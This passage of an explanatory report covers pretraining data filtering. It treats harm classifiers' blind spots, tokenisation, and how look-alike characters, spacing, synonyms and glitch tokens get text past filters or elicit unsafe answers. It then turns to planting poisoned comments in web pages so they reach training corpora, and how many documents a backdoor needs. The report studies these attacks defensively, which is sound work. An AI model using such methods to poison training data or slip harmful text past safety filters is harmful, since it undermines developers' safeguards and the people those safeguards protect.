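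Some newer results are better. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. It flagged 93.6% of the overt harmful messages and 88.2% of the subtle ones. It did worst on love bombing, which is the use of excessive affection to gain influence over someone. It caught only 58.8% of those messages, which can consist entirely of compliments.

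These figures are probably too high. Language models wrote all 2,332 test messages, and two models wrote nearly all of them. On a small set of English messages from a third model, recall fell to 67.9%. A software company also commissioned and paid for the study.

Describing the codes to a model can help. *Cracking the Code* (2025) reports that telling language models how people encode hate consistently improved detection in Chinese and English. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), whose title translates a coded phrase from Chinese online reviews, tested several models after giving them a definition of coded language and some examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and no model had both the best precision and the best recall.

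A filter judges each page separately, so it can miss a term's second meaning. A language model trains on every page that uses the term and can presumably learn that meaning from how those pages use it.

### Harm that depends on context

Dolma's classifier scores each sentence separately, so it gives "Keep this between us until Saturday" the same score whether it comes from a friend planning a surprise party or a scammer who has just asked a stranger for a bank code. A classifier that scores the whole page at once can distinguish the harmless message from the fraudulent one, provided the page includes the request for the code.

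Sometimes the context is missing from the page. A caption might read "Guess who ate all the cake" under a photograph of a colleague, but text extraction drops the photograph. Neither the filter nor the model gets it, so the model can't learn whom the caption mocks. Missing context matters more when it is elsewhere in the corpus, such as on the next page of the same thread, because the model may still be trained on it.

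Tuteliq handled context fairly well in some of Tuzhykov's tests. The test set included pairs of nearly identical messages, one of which lacked the request for money or other harmful element. Tuteliq classified both messages correctly in 139 of 149 pairs.

But its recall depended heavily on who was speaking. It flagged 95.1% of messages from the person doing the harm, 89.9% from a current victim, and 63.6% from a bystander reporting it. Bystanders' reports should probably stay in training data, so failing to flag them would do little harm there. But the misses suggest that the service's score depends on how perpetrators typically phrase things as well as on the events described.

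### A harmful passage in a long page

Averaging sentence scores dilutes the effect of a single harmful sentence, just as a long page dilutes the effect of an insult on a fastText score. If a classifier gives 39 sentences a harm score of 0.02 and one a score of 0.90, the average is only 0.042, so a filter with a threshold of 0.4 keeps the page. A filter that uses the highest sentence score removes the page, but it is also more likely to remove long harmless pages, such as books and court rulings, because each additional sentence is another chance for a false alarm.

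In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu and colleagues split each page into chunks of 500 characters, scored the chunks with Perspective, and used the highest score for the page. Perspective still caught only 51% of the toxic pages, with 80% precision. They attribute the misses to Perspective's training, which mainly covered hate, sexual content and bias, while the test pages also included fraud and false medical claims.

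Scoring a page by its highest-scoring chunk also fails when the harm is spread across the page. An article might mention in one paragraph that a family arrived in May, and six paragraphs later that the thefts began in May. Each chunk is harmless on its own, but together they imply that the family is responsible for the thefts.

*Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on social media videos with a similar problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 33% of the harmful examples in one set and 18% in another. With guidance on the types of harm to look for, it recognized about 35% in both. GPT-5.4 recognized 12.5% of the harmful examples in the first set without guidance and about 19% with it. Both models correctly classified nearly all the harmless examples. Text may be easier than video, so these rates may not apply to web pages, but they suggest that using a more capable model does not solve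 the problem.

### Polite falsehoods

This sentence about apple scab, a fungal disease, describes a trial that never took place: "In a nine-year trial at the Halden Institute, copper nails in the trunk reduced apple scab by 62% (Moreau, 2011)." The sentence is calm, specific and apparently well sourced, so a toxicity classifier has nothing to flag, and a quality classifier may score it highly. A filter could catch it only by checking the claim against other sources or its own stored knowledge.

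GPT-4o has some of that knowledge, but when judging web pages it missed 43% of the toxic pages in the category that includes false medical claims. Mendu and colleagues print two passages that it labelled differently. One, which GPT-4o labelled topical rather than toxic, reports in a neutral tone that a German doctor published findings in 1987 that microwaves change DNA and can lead to cancer. The other, which it labelled toxic, warns in alarmed language that a vaccine releases "massive doses" of a protein into the brain. The difference in tone may explain the different labels, though two examples cannot establish that.

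### Languages and dialects

"Awa an bile yer heid" is Scots for "go and boil your head", a mild way of telling someone to go away. A classifier trained on English Wikipedia comments will have had few or none of these words in its training data, so it has little basis for a score. If a dialect word appears in the training comments mostly in quarrels, the classifier may flag friendly messages that contain it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers rarely study such effects. One exception they name is Dolma's developers, who tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

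Language filters make related mistakes. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, read 200 lines that a classifier had marked as non-English in each of several corpora. In Stories, a collection of narrative text, 55 of the 200 were English, and many of these were bits of dialogue. Misclassified lines were often short and in non-standard English.

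Evidence on languages other than English is mixed. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training data. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 58%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with added context in the prompt, reached a recall of 79% but flagged 21% of harmless comments.

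Tuzhykov found no such gap for Ukrainian. Tuteliq caught 92.6% of harmful messages in Ukrainian, compared with 88.6% in English and 97.9% in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. But it also flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English. The Surzhyk set had only 95 messages, which were synthetic and covered fraud and bullying, topics that may follow similar patterns in any language. The result is a good reason not to assume that every filter fails outside English, but it is weak evidence about languages with far less text online.

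### GPT-2's French

A filter that removes whole pages in an unwanted language or category still leaves short passages of such text in the pages it keeps. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned from passages like these.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI removed documents that were less than 50% English. This left English pages with some French, such as a news story that quotes a politician in French and then translates the quotation. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, ran a language detector on the filtered text and found only 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the total.

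Radford and colleagues then gave GPT-2 a few pairs of English and French sentences and a new sentence to translate. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English and 5 from English to French. The best system at the time that had also learned without translated sentence pairs scored 33.5 from French to English. GPT-2 translated poorly, but the researchers had not expected it to translate at all.

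The fragments were useful partly because many came with a translation. When a French sentence is followed by its English meaning, a model can use the French words to better predict the English ones. GPT-2 also had a strong command of English, which probably explains why it translated better into English than into French. Likewise, a few sentences about a dangerous procedure could be more useful to a model that has already learned the underlying science from harmless textbooks.

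The comparison has limits, because a model can learn from text that a filter misses only if there is enough of it or it is complete enough. Ten megabytes is tiny next to WebText, but it is still about twenty novels' worth of text. The same filter left less text in languages such as Bangla, and the largest GPT-2 model often produced Bangla characters that did not form words.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer found similar leftovers in other corpora that were supposed to be in English. Less than 1% of each corpus was non-English, but that was up to 406 million tokens. RoBERTa, an early language model trained on such text, tended to label parts of speech better in languages that made up more of its training data, with a correlation between 0.59 and 0.67. The link was weaker for BERT and T5, probably because their tokenisers handled some scripts badly. OpenAI used only quality filtering on most of GPT-3's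 training data, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that 7% of the words were not English.

### Harms without a filter

A reply on the gardening forum might read, "You should ask Martin about it. He lives at 14 Mill Lane and is usually out until six." It is polite and accurate, but it tells strangers where Martin lives and when his house is empty. A toxicity filter isn't designed to catch this, and patterns for email addresses and phone numbers don't match it. Some harms also depend on local custom. Mendu and colleagues mention that a page recommending head massages could offend people in cultures where the head is sacred, which their own policy does not cover. (Some fine-tuning data can even change a model's behaviour without containing a single harmful sentence.)

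The most detailed evidence on such gaps is an audit that Stranisci and colleagues published in June 2026. They ran four filters on sentences from 102,727 English pages in Common Crawl: the C4 word list, the HateBase word list, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. These were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, from academic research.

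None of the filters flagged 257,210 of the sentences. The guardrails called between 3,921 and 10,800 of these unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%, for quite different reasons:

| Guardrail | Most common reasons, as a share of its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, weapons 6.7% |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
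| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8%, sexual content 19.7% |

Most of the sentences that Llama Guard flagged concern property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. MD-Judge's largest category is more troubling because three of the filters are meant to catch hateful or toxic text, yet all 2,948 sentences in that category had passed every filter.

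In one published example, a woman's advertisement offering a "very exclusive service" to a courteous, respectful man passed all four filters because none of its words is on a list. Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified it as unsafe. They also flagged another published example, an advertisement for cannabis sweets that had passed the filters.

### How far to trust the audit

The guardrails' verdicts can be wrong. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard's agreement with the other two was only 0.34 and 0.30. Guardrails are built to check conversations, but here they received single sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them. All three labeled a partisan sentence about immigration and asylum unsafe, although an annotator thought removing it would lose political viewpoints.

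Two linguistics students went through 500 of the sentences and marked which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. At the second rate, they would have removed only about 256 of the 2,948 toxic sentences. But that rate may well not apply, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Systems are probably wrong more often on such sentences, so the annotators may have kept more of them than they would of ordinary flagged text.

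The students themselves agreed on 85% of the sentences, yet their kappa was only 0.46. The formula explains the difference:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o = 0.85$ and $\kappa = 0.46$, $p_e$ is about 0.72. Both students wanted to keep most sentences, so they would often have agreed even if each had chosen at random in the same proportions. Other annotators might keep different sentences, and the researchers describe the annotation as a first pass.

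The unflagged sentences came from the same documents as the flagged ones, so harmful text may be more common among them than on the web in general. The paper also gives a total of 308,308 sentences for the combined set, but the reported 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869.

Even with these doubts, the audit is good evidence that common filters do not cover whole categories of harm, but weaker evidence for how many harmful sentences they miss. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar limit in guardrails. The guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, but several missed more harmful text of kinds that their documentation does not cover.

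### Harmless text about minorities

The same audit looked at which groups the filters and guardrails flag most. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, each system flagged these shares:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
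| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

(Cisgender people are those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth.) The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged sentences that mention transgender people more often, by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. The other three filters did not, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing at its default threshold. The sexual terms on the C4 list probably explain much of its increase. In one case, systems flagged a sentence that annotators would have kept, from a review that called a drag queen one of the "most compelling characters".

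These percentages cover only sentences that had already triggered a filter, so they do not measure how likely a sentence about transgender people is to be removed. Suppose two groups have 1,000 sentences each. In the first group, a word list flags 100 sentences and a classifier flags another 100, so the list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences. In the second, the list again flags 100 but the classifier flags only 30 others. The list's share rises to 77%, although it flags the same number of sentences in both groups. Measuring the likelihood of removal would require comparing flag rates across all mentions of each group.

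The results are most extreme for mentions of Central America. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of them and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, perhaps adult advertisements.

The annotators gave reasons for both removing and keeping sentences. The most common reason for keeping one, given for 76 sentences, was that it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier had flagged one of these, which described how doctors examine warts. For another 37, the annotators said removal would reduce a group's representation in the corpus.

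### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

Developers can catch more subtle text by lowering the threshold, but subtle harmful text tends to score in the same range as ordinary text. Here is an invented corpus of a million documents, sorted by the score that a toxicity classifier gives them:

| Score | Overtly harmful | Subtly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 450 | 20 | 1,000 |
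| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40 | 80 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 10 | 200 | 90,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 899,000 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter catches 470 of the 1,000 harmful documents and removes 1,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches 120 more harmful documents and removes another 9,000 harmless ones, or 75 for each additional catch. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches another 210 and removes about 430 more harmless documents for each. The last 200 harmful documents score no higher than most harmless text, so the filter can't catch them without removing nearly everything. Lowering the threshold will disproportionately remove harmless text that superficially resembles abuse, such as dialect, medical advice and people's writing about their own identity.

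Lowering the threshold can occasionally catch more harmful messages without flagging more harmless ones. On English messages about gambling, Tuteliq gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, but it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones because its threshold for action was too high for that test.

Hu shows how far models can lean toward labeling text harmful or harmless. The benchmark combines seven public tests with about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. One test consists of statements about social groups, chosen because their hostility is implicit.

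| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% |

OLMo missed a statement that would exclude a group but contained no slur, while Llama and Mistral flagged someone's harmless description of themselves. Among the smaller models, those with fewer false alarms usually missed more harmful items. But GPT-5.4 mini flagged about as many harmless items as OLMo and missed far fewer harmful ones, and Gemma made fewer errors of both kinds than Mistral. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do, but the developer then has to pay to run that model on billions of pages.

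## Turning text into tokens

The tokeniser splits the remaining pages into the tokens that the model takes as input. Most filters have already run by then, on characters or on their own tokens, so a filter and the model can receive different versions of the same page.

### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It began in 1994 as a way to compress files, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words. BPE starts with single characters as tokens, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

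Take an invented corpus that contains "prune" five times, "run" four times, "pruning" three times and "sun" twice:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | How "prune" is split now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + n | 14 | un | p, r, un, e |
| 2 | r + un | 12 | run | p, run, e |
| 3 | p + run | 8 | prun | prun, e |
| 4 | prun + e | 5 | prune | prune |

The vocabulary now has 12 tokens: the eight original letters and four made by merging. To split new text, the tokeniser applies the merges in the same order. The word "prune" becomes one token. The word "runes", which is not in the corpus, becomes "run", "e" and "s". The misspelling "pruen" never has "u" next to "n", so no merge applies and it stays as five letters.

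Real tokenisers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can split any text. They also perform far more merges. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenisers, lists vocabularies of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3.

### Unicode normalisation

Computers store each character as a number from the Unicode standard, and two texts that look identical can consist of different numbers. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode normalisation converts such variants to one form. It comes in several strengths, including NFC, which only merges different ways of storing the same character, and NFKC, which also replaces decorative versions with plain ones:

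| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" followed by an accent | é | é |
| Gothic "T" | Unchanged | Plain "T" |
| Cyrillic letter that looks like "a" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last row matters most for filters. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that normalisation cannot turn look-alike letters into the same character, so developers need a separate table that lists them.

Odd characters don't always signal bad intent. *Data interference* (2025) describes look-alike characters as widespread on social media. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some invisible characters in the vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models to a Wikipedia text-extraction program that had mishandled images of the English flag.

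### Special tokens and chat markers

Developers add some tokens by hand. One marks the end of a document, and others mark where the user's or the model's turn begins in a conversation. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for two open-weight models, describes a tokeniser that extends GPT-4o's with tokens for a chat format, bringing the total to 201,088 tokens.

A programming tutorial may spell out a control marker, such as an end-of-document marker, in ordinary characters. If the tokeniser treats the marker as plain text, it splits it into pieces and the model learns what the marker looks like in writing. If the tokeniser converts it to the corresponding special token, the model receives a control signal in the middle of a page. An end-of-document marker would then split the tutorial in two, and chat markers could make part of it look like a real conversation.

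Land and Bartolo found that models had often been trained on special tokens that should never have occurred in their training text, such as one that stands for a hidden word. They think the likely cause is that the text included code and guides about language models, and that tokenisers accepted the markers in ordinary input. They didn't measure whether this changed how the models behave. It is probably safest to let only the developer's own software insert special tokens, and to split anything that resembles one in a scraped page into ordinary tokens.

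### When the filter and the model read different text

Suppose a word list contains "prune", and a page spells the word with a look-alike character in place of the "u". The characters differ, so the list doesn't match the word. The altered word probably wasn't in a fastText classifier's training data, so it adds little to the score. A transformer's tokenizer splits it into rare tokens that the model has not learned to associate with anything. Invisible characters and extra spaces between letters have much the same effect, because they stop the tokenizer from merging the letters into the usual tokens.

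The language model also receives unusual pieces for that one word, but the rest of the page reaches it unchanged. C4's word list removed a whole page for a single match, so altering one word could keep an otherwise readable page in the dataset. The model may be able to infer the altered word from the sentence around it, and if the same spelling recurs on many pages, it can learn it like any other rare word. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) cites research showing that some models cope well with unusual splits. The characters in that research were unchanged, however, so look-alike characters may be harder for a model.

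Most available measurements are of the filter. The best one for a harm filter comes from *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier. Its developers applied six kinds of disguise to 520 prompts. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.496 out of a possible 1 on plain text and fell to an average of 0.405 on the disguised prompts. The disguises changed 8.7% of its individual verdicts.

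A classifier's error rate on disguised text depends on the type of disguise. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) tested a version of HateBERT trained on disguised Korean text. The model misclassified 27% of texts respelled without changing their pronunciation, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with added symbols and emojis.

Researchers have tested look-alike characters more on detectors of AI-written text than on harm filters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a detector based on RoBERTa caught every unaltered sample, 87% after researchers replaced 5% of the characters (about 14 per text) with look-alikes, and 59% after they replaced 20%. The results show that look-alikes can get text past a detector, but they don't measure how much harmful text would escape a harm filter, which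 relies on different clues.

### What cleaning the text restores

Developers can undo many disguises by cleaning the text before the filter scores it. For the Polish classifier, cleaning completely reversed the look-alike letters, recovered 6.9 of the 9.1 points lost, and reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.7% to 3.0%.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a similar procedure on nine detectors of AI-written text. They removed invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, collapsed repeated spaces and applied NFKC:

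| Change to the text | Detection after cleaning, compared with unaltered text |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 99–100% |
| Look-alike letters | 86–103% |
| Extra spaces | 90–100% |

Cleaning the text did not help against synonyms, because no lookup table can recover the original words. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, one of the best detectors caught 30% of the AI-written texts, down from 74%. Synonyms can also get harmful text past a filter that relies on particular words.

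A longer table of look-alikes removes more substituted characters but can also do more damage to ordinary text. The full Unicode list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, against 61.8% for the short table. But it also altered 15% of the unmodified documents, compared with 3%, and made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag more human writing. One reason is that it turns some capital letters into different lower-case ones. On a Russian page, either table would replace ordinary Cyrillic letters with Latin ones.

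A table that is too small can also make a filter miss disguised text. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), one model for detecting fraudulent emails caught 93% of disguised samples with a full table and 51% with an empty one. Another model, which counts words and short phrases, caught about 99% with either table, so some filters gain much more from cleaning than others.

Developers can clean a copy of the text for the filter to score and leave the corpus unchanged. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on another detector of AI-written text, recommends training the classifier on uncleaned text, because cleaning would remove disguised examples it could learn from.

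Removing odd characters does not decode text that a standard program has turned into a string of letters and digits, so encoded text needs another remedy. The stop-word rule would remove a page made up entirely of encoded text, since it contains no common English words, but a short encoded passage in a normal article would pass. Such text does reach training data. Land and Bartolo traced several strange tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document full of encoded strings. How much a model learns from the hidden message presumably depends on whether it has also learned the encoding.

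### Under-trained tokens

Before training a model, developers build its tokeniser, usually from a smaller sample of text. A string that is common in that sample gets its own token. The developers may then remove the pages containing that string, or train the model on different data. The token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has hardly ever seen it and may respond to it with nonsense.

Land and Bartolo developed a way to find under-trained tokens. Every token has a vector that training adjusts, and rarely seen tokens end up with vectors similar to those of tokens known to be unused. The researchers ranked the vocabulary by this similarity and took the top 2%. They then asked the model to repeat each one, and counted a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Typically 0.1–1% of a vocabulary met this test.

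Models that borrowed another model's tokeniser had more of them:

| Tokeniser | Model | Under-trained tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J, trained on other data | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7, trained on other data | 178 |

GPT-NeoX had few under-trained tokens, probably because its developers used the same corpus for the tokeniser and the model. Its tokeniser did not suit OLMo nearly as well.

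More recent counts are much higher, mostly because they use a broader definition. Tang and colleagues asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on 11.9% to 19.5% of the tokens, and failed to repeat 6.8% to 9.6% exactly. Even the narrower count includes many word fragments that seldom occur on their own, such as "rastructure", so these figures are not evidence that the problem has grown since 2024.

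These faulty tokens can also affect safety. Tang and colleagues inserted some into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of those requests. When they replaced each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model, the figure fell to 6.1%.

### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A model's vocabulary can contain evidence of text that developers would rather not have collected. GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified 773 of these tokens (46.6%) as pollution, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 related to pornography. They found no polluted tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4, the previous generation.

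GPT-4o could repeat 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. One explanation is that OpenAI built the tokeniser on unfiltered pages and later removed the spam. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the spam stayed in the pretraining text and was missing only from later training. They point out that the models often answer one spam token with another, as if they had learned that the two occur together. They also found a news page in mC4, an open multilingual corpus, with ordinary text in the middle and gambling spam at both ends. Only OpenAI could confirm which explanation is right, and each may be true for different tokens.

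### Unequal splitting across languages

A language that is rare in the tokeniser's sample gets few merges, so its words break into many pieces, as the misspelling "pruen" does. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites a finding that the same content can take 2 to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

This makes text in those languages more expensive to process, and it can also weaken filters. Suppose a page takes 1,000 tokens in English and 15,000 in the worst-served language. A classifier that accepts at most 1,024 tokens would examine the whole English page but only about 7% of the other version.

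A larger vocabulary does not necessarily narrow the gap between languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested a tokeniser designed to treat languages more equally. When its vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 tokens, the gap between English and Southeast Asian languages widened by 36%, because English gained more from the extra merges. Some models process raw bytes without merging them, but their sequences are much longer.

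### What the merge list reveals

Outsiders can use the order of the merges to estimate what a tokeniser was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fact that each merge joined the most frequent pair at that point. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in computer code but rare elsewhere.

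Here is an invented example with two pairs, A and B, and their counts per thousand pairs of text:

| | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 10 | 1 |
| Pair B | 2 | 7 |

If the tokeniser merged B first, B must have been at least as frequent as A in the whole sample. Let $\alpha$ be the share of English:

$$2\alpha + 7(1-\alpha) \ge 10\alpha + 1(1-\alpha)$$

This gives $\alpha \le 0.43$, so English made up at most 43% of the sample. Thousands of merges each give a limit like this, and together the limits leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures. On tokenisers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the method was typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, but for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was off by more than one percentage point.

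Hayase and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's tokeniser was trained on text that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on text that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on text that was 39% non-English. These figures describe the text used to train the tokenisers, which may differ from the text used to pretrain the models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use one token's position in the vocabulary to estimate that pages related to a single pornographic performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They could not check this estimate against the data.

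Developers can limit what outsiders learn by publishing the vocabulary without the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can work without the list and that the vocabulary alone reveals less.

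## Planted documents in pretraining data

Some of GPT-4o's tokens come from gambling pages that spammers probably wrote to attract gamblers, not to change a language model. Someone who wants to change a model has to get text into its training corpus, and enough of it to have an effect. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems in separate experiments.

### From a comment box to the corpus

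An attacker doesn't need to buy a lapsed web address or time an edit to Wikipedia, because many sites let visitors add text to their pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment aimed at a random crawled page would end up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{extraction keeps the comment}) \times P(\text{filters keep the page})$$

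Someone who wants models to recommend a certain brand of pruning shears might try to post a comment praising it under the apple-tree post. The comment can reach the training data only if the site has a comment section, the text extractor keeps the comment, and the whole page then passes the filters.

For the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025 and found a comment platform on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through Resiliparse and the filters used for Olmo 3:

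| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page takes comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on form | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages, so the chance of inclusion is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

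The filters discard most of these pages, but rarely because of the planted comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the researchers do not consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted comments. The filters score whole pages, and 37.5 words change the score of a long page very little. In one test, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed with a quality score of 0.003, because the minimum for its topic was 0.00001.

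The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly. This is only mildly reassuring, because better wording can't help much if the comment hardly affects those decisions.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% of pages that take comments with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. Someone would have to post on just over half of these pages to exceed Wikipedia's share, so the comparison shows how much of the web is exposed, not how much of it one campaign would reach.

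### Where the estimate could be wrong

Many sites require an account to comment. Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comments and found that 84,429 of them, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. (The 372,883 pages exceed the total number in the main scan, so the two counts must come from different samples.) If an attacker could use only pages that don't require an account, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%.

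The estimate also leaves out moderation. Site owners and spam filters delete many comments, but the researchers could not detect these protections in stored HTML. They tested posting on their own copies of WordPress, which runs 85.2% of the comment pages, but used default settings and no moderator. A comment must also stay up until a crawler returns to the page, which may take months or never happen.

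The number of planted comments that reach the training data also depends on how strict the quality filter is. Olmo 3's quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remaining pages, while DCLM's keeps about 10% of what it scores. A developer who filters as strictly as DCLM would include fewer planted comments, but also fewer ordinary pages.

An attacker can make planted comments more likely to reach the training data by using the published filters to find the kinds of pages that tend to pass, then commenting on those. Graf and colleagues also expect languages with little text online to be more exposed, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training text in those languages.

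### Why advertisements fail as a route

Advertisers also put text on pages they don't own, and can reach thousands of sites by paying an advertising network. But Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in stored pages from Common Crawl. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders. The network uses a script to fill these slots when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts.

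Running the scripts hardly helps. When the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser, 75.9% of the slots filled with an iframe, a separate page displayed inside the main one. Browsers keep an iframe's contents apart from the host page, so text extraction misses them. Another 5.6% of the slots put text on the page, but it was topics suggested by Google and stray code, with nothing from an advertiser.

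This result covers only advertisements that a network places automatically. A sponsored article is part of the page's ordinary text and would presumably survive extraction. But each site's owner has to accept it, which makes it harder to place on thousands of sites.

### What survives a rewrite

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what this does to planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter, added several kinds of planted text, and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia:

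| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger next to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a text and drops whatever looks like an error, so it removed most of the triggers but left about two-thirds of the product claims. The comment about pruning shears would probably remain, with its English improved.

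### How many documents a backdoor needs

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

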